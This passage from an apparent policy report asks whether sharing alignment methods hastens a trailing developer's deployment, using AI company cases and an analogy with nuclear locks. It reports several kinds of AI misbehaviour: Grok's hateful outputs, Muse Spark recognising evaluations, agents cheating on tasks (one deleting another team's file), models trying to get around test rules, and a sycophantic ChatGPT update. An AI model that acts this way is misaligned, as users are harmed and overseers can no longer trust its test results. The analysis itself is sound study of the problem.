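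This looks like ordinary unreliability. Daring Fireball gives the example of a user asking when their mother's flight lands. Siri has to find the right email, ignore the ones about old trips, look up the flight's current status and get the answer right every time. A system that picks last year's flight isn't pursuing an aim of its own. Willison had earlier guessed that Apple was worried about security, because an assistant that reads emails from strangers and can act on private data is an easy target for hidden instructions. Apple never gave that reason publicly.

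In June 2025, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, was still asking for more time for the new Siri to reach the company's "high-quality bar", according to Fortune (2025). Apple released it to the public on 14 September 2026, 18 months after announcing the delay. Mike Rockwell, who had taken over the project, said Apple tore down the old system and rebuilt it (Christoffel, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, 2026). Apple also used Google's Gemini models to train the replacement, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026).

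Apple is an example of a trailing company that held back a faulty product and released it after getting help from Google, which was ahead. But Google gave Apple access to more capable models, which is much more help than a method for making Apple's own models work as intended. Alignment research alone might have done little for Siri.

Apple also had less to lose than Google by waiting. People kept buying iPhones without the new Siri, whereas ChatGPT threatened the search business that earns most of Google's money. This fits the finding of Stafford and colleagues that a laggard is more likely to wait when losing the race would do it less harm, though two companies are too few to confirm it.

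### xAI releases Grok on schedule

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also answers users publicly on the social network X. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and changed the instructions. It launched its next flagship model, Grok 4, the following night.

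Three days after the launch, xAI apologised and blamed the outburst on new instructions that had been active for 16 hours. These had told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Grok took this much further than xAI says it intended, so the episode was partly a failure of alignment. But removing a few lines of text stopped it. The episode didn't put customers off for long either. On 14 July the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, similar to those it gave xAI's leading rivals.

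A later scandal concerned misuse. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children, and xAI restricted the feature after governments intervened. Grok's safeguards had already tested badly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives average scores for eight companies' models on a safety test scored out of 1. Grok 4 came last with 0.40, behind DeepSeek's R1 at 0.48 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 0.93. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 was still much cheaper to trick into helping with attacks than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

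These results count against the claim, made by some of Graylin's Chinese contacts, that developers neglect safety because they lack chips. xAI had some of the world's largest data centres and still ranked below all three Chinese developers in the Stanford test. Chinese companies might do more testing if they had more chips, but xAI's record is no reason to expect it.

How reliable a system has to be before launch depends heavily on who will use it. Apple had refused to ship a Siri that succeeded at least two-thirds of the time. By late September xAI was selling Grok 4.7 for work lasting several hours, though it completed only 46.3 percent of tasks in a test of long coding jobs and 19.6 percent in a test of legal work (Cross, 2026, *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*). Those tasks are harder than Siri's, and a programmer expects to check an agent's work, while someone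 driving to the airport just trusts the arrival time Siri gives.

### Meta's models weren't good enough

Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, in April 2025. The following month the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release from spring to autumn or later, because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify launching it. Meta never released Behemoth.

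In March 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta had also delayed its next flagship model, code-named Avocado, because it trailed competitors' models in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Meta launched it in April as Muse Spark, so this delay lasted only weeks.

Weak performance is a good explanation for both delays, and neither newspaper reported that misalignment was the cause. Before Meta launched Muse Spark, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, so this finding makes every other alignment test of Muse Spark less trustworthy. Meta disclosed the finding in its launch announcement and wrote that it deserved more research, but decided that it wasn't a reason to hold the model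 back.

Safety may have influenced Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark's weights private. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open. But Meta had spent billions of dollars on the new team behind Muse Spark, so it also had a strong commercial reason not to give the model away.

### How often models on sale cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives these results:

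| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0 to 19.5% |
| four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (the true rate for Opus 5.5 could be from about 1 to 8 percent) but far too small to explain the difference between Astra and Grok. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

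OpenAI and Anthropic, the two American leaders, made the seven models that cheated least. Trailing companies seem to sell agents that cheat more, and a high cheating rate evidently didn't keep Grok 4.7 off the market. Its developer may not have known the rate, since Gray Swan published its results more than two months after Grok 4.7 was released. Fixing the cheating would probably not have led to an earlier launch, though it could have increased the agent's use afterwards.

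Being behind doesn't fully explain why a company's models cheat. Google makes some of the strongest models in the world, and it sells both Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8 percent of runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated far more often. Anthropic sold Opus 5 before it had Opus 5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five models, all from the leaders OpenAI and Anthropic, by having them break into simulated systems to find hidden strings of text. All five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

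OpenAI has also launched a misaligned model despite a warning. In April 2025 it updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users liked it in trials, so the company released it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, after the public noticed. It became more cautious when its models broke into another company, and paused parts of its work on Astra.

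### From four companies to a state

Of these products, only Google's chatbot might have come out much sooner with a better alignment method:

| Product | Obstacle | How long it held | What ended it | Time a better alignment method might have saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA and Bard | false or offensive answers, and the risk to Google's reputation | 22 months | ChatGPT's launch | a year or more before ChatGPT, weeks after it |
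| Apple's Siri | unreliability | 18 months after the announced delay | a rebuilt system, trained with Google's models | probably little |
| xAI's Grok 4 | none that delayed the launch | no wait | did not apply | none |
| Meta's Behemoth | weak performance | never released | Meta moved on to other models | none |
| Meta's Muse Spark | weak performance | weeks | probably further development | none |

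Google's record suggests that a company can hold a product back over alignment problems while it feels secure, then accept the same problems once it has visibly fallen behind. If states behave this way, sharing an alignment method would speed up a rival that feels secure more than one that is desperate.

However, states and companies face different risks. Google worried about its brand, and customers sued Apple for advertising Siri features that it hadn't delivered. A government that deploys a faulty system in secret may face neither problem, which would make it less cautious. But it can't undo a military accident the way OpenAI withdrew an update. Chinese state banks, which are responsible for their customers' money, may behave more like Apple, while start-ups such as Moonshot may behave more like xAI.

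This section also covers only four companies, chosen because their delays and failures became famous. Like the Chinese release records, these cases leave out models that companies quietly shelved because they couldn't trust them.

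## Nuclear safety devices and the fear of faster deployment

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links (PALs), locks that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating until somebody enters the right code. During the Cold War, American officials and scientists told the Soviet Union about these locks. About forty years later, the United States decided not to give them to Pakistan, and some experts warned that Pakistan would use them to keep its weapons closer to launch.

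### How a lock can make a weapon readier

A PAL is essentially a switch in the weapon's firing circuit, as Sanger and Broad (2007) explain in the *New York Times* article *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms*. The right code starts a timer for arming and detonation. After a fixed number of wrong codes, most switches disable themselves, and some set off a small explosion that ruins the warhead. Designers bury the switch deep inside the weapon. In *Securing Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Complex*, Albright (2001) distinguishes a PAL from a locked box or a control added to the firing electronics later, either of which a thief could get around fairly easily.

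A country without such locks can protect its weapons by keeping them in pieces. The Pakistani weapons scientist Samar Mubarik Mund said in 2013 that Pakistan stored each warhead in three or four parts at three or four places and assembled it only at the last moment. A thief or rogue officer would have to raid several sites. But assembly takes time, and an enemy who bombs one site may make the parts at the others useless.

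If a nuclear weapon has a good lock, a state can leave it assembled on a missile and move it around the countryside while its leaders keep the code. The lock makes each assembled weapon safer, but it also removes a reason to keep weapons disassembled.

Suppose a lock cuts the daily chance that somebody misuses an assembled weapon by 90 percent. A country that already keeps all its weapons assembled gets the full benefit. Another country assembles its weapons for only ten days a year, during crises. If having the lock leads it to keep them assembled all year, it has 36.5 times as many days of exposure at a tenth of the daily risk, so its total risk is about 3.7 times what it was. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the risk that somebody steals the parts from storage.

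### Telling the Soviet Union

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. That December the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a speech at the University of Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. American scientists also discussed such controls with Soviet colleagues.

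Officials told Sanger and Broad that the United States had shared ideas about the safeguards, not the technologies themselves, although RAND describes this as sharing technology. Those ideas were probably enough for Soviet engineers, who had already built hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet Union did acquire advanced controls of its own. After the Cold War, the two countries went further and declassified some warhead information to work together on the security of Russian weapons.

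The Soviet Union was building a large arsenal and preparing to use it quickly whether or not it had American locks. Its missiles became quicker to launch during the 1960s, as models that could stand fuelled in their silos replaced ones that crews had to fuel before launch. Locks may have made Soviet leaders more comfortable with this change, but better missiles and fear of an American attack are enough to explain it. The case suggests that sharing safety devices does little to speed up a rival that is already deploying, though it doesn't rule out some effect.

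RAND instead emphasises the earlier contact between American and Soviet experts. It argues that the lack of such contact later impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

### Why Pakistan didn't get American locks

American officials debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, after Pakistan's first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 1998 the Clinton administration still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its weapons. In 2001 many of the government's nuclear experts favoured offering PALs because they thought terrorists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. According to Sanger and Broad, the Bush administration decided that the law didn't allow it. Some officials also feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, and the same fear had kept the Clinton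 administration from sharing them with China. Pakistan suspected that American locks might contain a secret "kill switch".

The United States instead spent almost $100 million over six years on training, fences, surveillance systems, helicopters and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Pakistan often refused to show where it used the equipment. Its Foreign Office called the newspaper's account distorted and exaggerated, as Dawn reported in *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007).

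Pakistan might have refused the locks anyway. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who directed arms control in Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, writes in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* (Khan) that the staff accepted American training after 2001 but declined technology transfers as too intrusive. A lock has to fit the weapon, so Pakistan would have had to reveal details of its designs to get one.

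Sanger and Broad give no sign that officials were worried about readiness. RAND lists this concern among American policymakers' reasons, and outside experts were discussing it at the time. In *A New Equation* (Feinstein, Clad and colleagues, 2002), Lee Feinstein recommended withholding PALs from both India and Pakistan because the locks would make it easier to deploy weapons regularly. Lewis Dunn warned in the same collection that any help with security would raise each country's "nuclear comfort level" and might encourage it to build or deploy more weapons. Albright wanted assurance that American aid wouldn't lead Pakistan to store its warheads intact.

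Others argued that a state with nuclear weapons is more dangerous without locks on them. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wanted to share the locks with any country that acquired the bomb, including Iran if it did. In *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007), the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis recalls that after Pakistan's 1999 coup, a friend argued for declassifying basic information about these locks, known as permissive action links (PALs).

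The fear of faster deployment was real, but legal limits, secrecy and distrust could each have blocked the transfer on their own. Pakistan is therefore a weak precedent for withholding a safety technology mainly because a rival might deploy faster.

### Was Pakistan holding back?

Pakistan at first kept its nuclear weapons in pieces. Fear of unauthorised use could explain this if Pakistan was waiting for better locks, but Khan gives a different reason in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Khan, 2019). Pakistan initially wanted only to deter India in general, which didn't require weapons that were ready to fire. India also needed so long to mobilise its army that Pakistan would have had time to prepare.

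This changed because of the Kargil conflict of 1999, a ten-month military standoff in 2001 and 2002, and India's new nuclear doctrine of 2003. Pakistan then came to expect an attack with little or no notice, under an Indian plan known as Cold Start. Khan writes that a relaxed posture was no longer feasible. In 2011 Pakistan introduced Nasr, a missile with a range of 60 to 70 kilometres, meant to stop an Indian advance on the battlefield. Khalid Kidwai, who had run Pakistan's nuclear planning staff, later said that Pakistan had expected India to send in eight or nine brigades within two to four days.

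Pakistan's arsenal also grew. Albright's institute estimated that Pakistan had enough material for 30 to 50 weapons at the end of 1999. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it has about 170 warheads. Both figures are uncertain, but they suggest that the arsenal has at least tripled.

Pakistan did all this without American PALs, but it may have had locks of its own. Khan thinks Pakistani warheads probably have codes built in during assembly, and that the planning staff releases them only after the national command authorises use. Pakistan also requires two people, and in some cases three, to act together. Khan doubts that its technology matches what the superpowers had. Still, if Pakistan built locks good enough for its own commanders, withholding the American ones may have delayed its preparations somewhat without preventing them.

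In peacetime, Pakistan still kept its warheads apart from its missiles, according to Khan's 2019 account. Its readiness rose mainly in its weapons and its plans for a sudden crisis, and there is no public evidence that it keeps assembled weapons on missiles every day. American code locks could have made that kind of deployment easier, but Pakistan may have other reasons for storing the parts separately. Albright suggests that the warheads may not be safe enough to keep assembled because they could detonate by accident, which a code lock wouldn't prevent.

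Dunn also expected Indian or Pakistani leaders to deploy in a crisis if they believed they had to, despite fears of losing control. Concern about safety could then limit readiness in quiet times but fail to do so in a crisis, when an accident or unauthorised launch would be especially likely to start a war.

The most direct evidence for the fear of faster deployment concerns India. Albright retells a story from Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, who had heard it from a senior Russian official. Indian nuclear officials had reportedly asked Russia for help making PALs, explaining that the devices would let them keep weapons at higher readiness while assuring political leaders that the weapons were safe. This is just what Feinstein feared, and a state's own officials rarely give that reason. But the story reached Albright third-hand, and it doesn't establish whether India got the help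 or changed its posture because of it.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

PALs protect against people who misuse a weapon. The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb worried about a danger in the technology itself. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested to Robert Oppenheimer's small group in Berkeley that a bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion released enough heat to cause others, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

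Oppenheimer took this danger seriously enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project. Compton later wrote that they had agreed the bomb must never be made unless calculations reliably ruled out the danger. The Americans accepted this condition while they feared that Germany was ahead of them.

Hans Bethe soon found that the reaction would almost certainly die out, because the hot gas would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. Further calculations supported this. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test, and still recommended more work on the question.

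The worry doesn't seem to have delayed the test of 16 July 1945. The project didn't have enough plutonium for a bomb until that summer, about three years after Bethe's calculation. In the earlier formula, the safety date came long before the date the plutonium was ready, so an instant answer in 1942 would have saved no time. Scientists in a race can agree in principle to stop, as these did, but we don't know whether they would have kept to the agreement if the calculations had still been unclear in July 1945.

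### How far the comparison applies to AI

The effect that Feinstein and Dunn feared could occur with AI. A bank that keeps an AI agent away from customer accounts protects itself much as Pakistan does by storing a warhead in pieces. If the bank gets a method that seems to control the agent, it may give the agent access to those accounts. Each action the agent takes would be safer, but a failure could do far more damage.

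A state can build and deploy a bomb without a PAL, however, and adding one doesn't make the explosion larger. An alignment method such as human-feedback training, by contrast, also makes the AI product more useful, so sharing it could increase a laggard's use of AI even if unsolved alignment problems had never held the laggard back.

A PAL also differs from an alignment technique in that it stops unauthorised people from using a weapon. Its closest equivalents in AI are safeguards against misuse and theft. A similar control would not stop an AI system from pursuing the wrong aim for an authorised user. The worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere is closer to loss of control, but Bethe could largely settle it with known physics. Nobody has a comparable calculation for whether an advanced AI system will behave as intended.

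An AI developer also loses more by waiting than a nuclear state does. A stored nuclear weapon can still deter an enemy, so Pakistan gave up little by keeping its warheads in pieces until it began to fear a sudden attack. An AI system that nobody runs earns no money and does no research. Other things being equal, a trailing AI power has more reason than Pakistan had to deploy before it feels safe.

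The nuclear cases suggest ways to share less. Dunn recommended teaching procedures over supplying hardware, and helping to secure weapons in production and storage more than in deployment. For AI, this would favour helping to prevent theft of unreleased models and to contain agents during training, but it would not address many of the dangers of deployed systems.

In the 1970s the United States also helped France without handing over designs. French scientists described their warhead ideas, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. A leading AI developer could comment on a laggard's safety plans in the same way and keep its own methods private. But if the laggard was delaying deployment only until it knew its plan was sound, that confirmation alone could lead it to deploy sooner.
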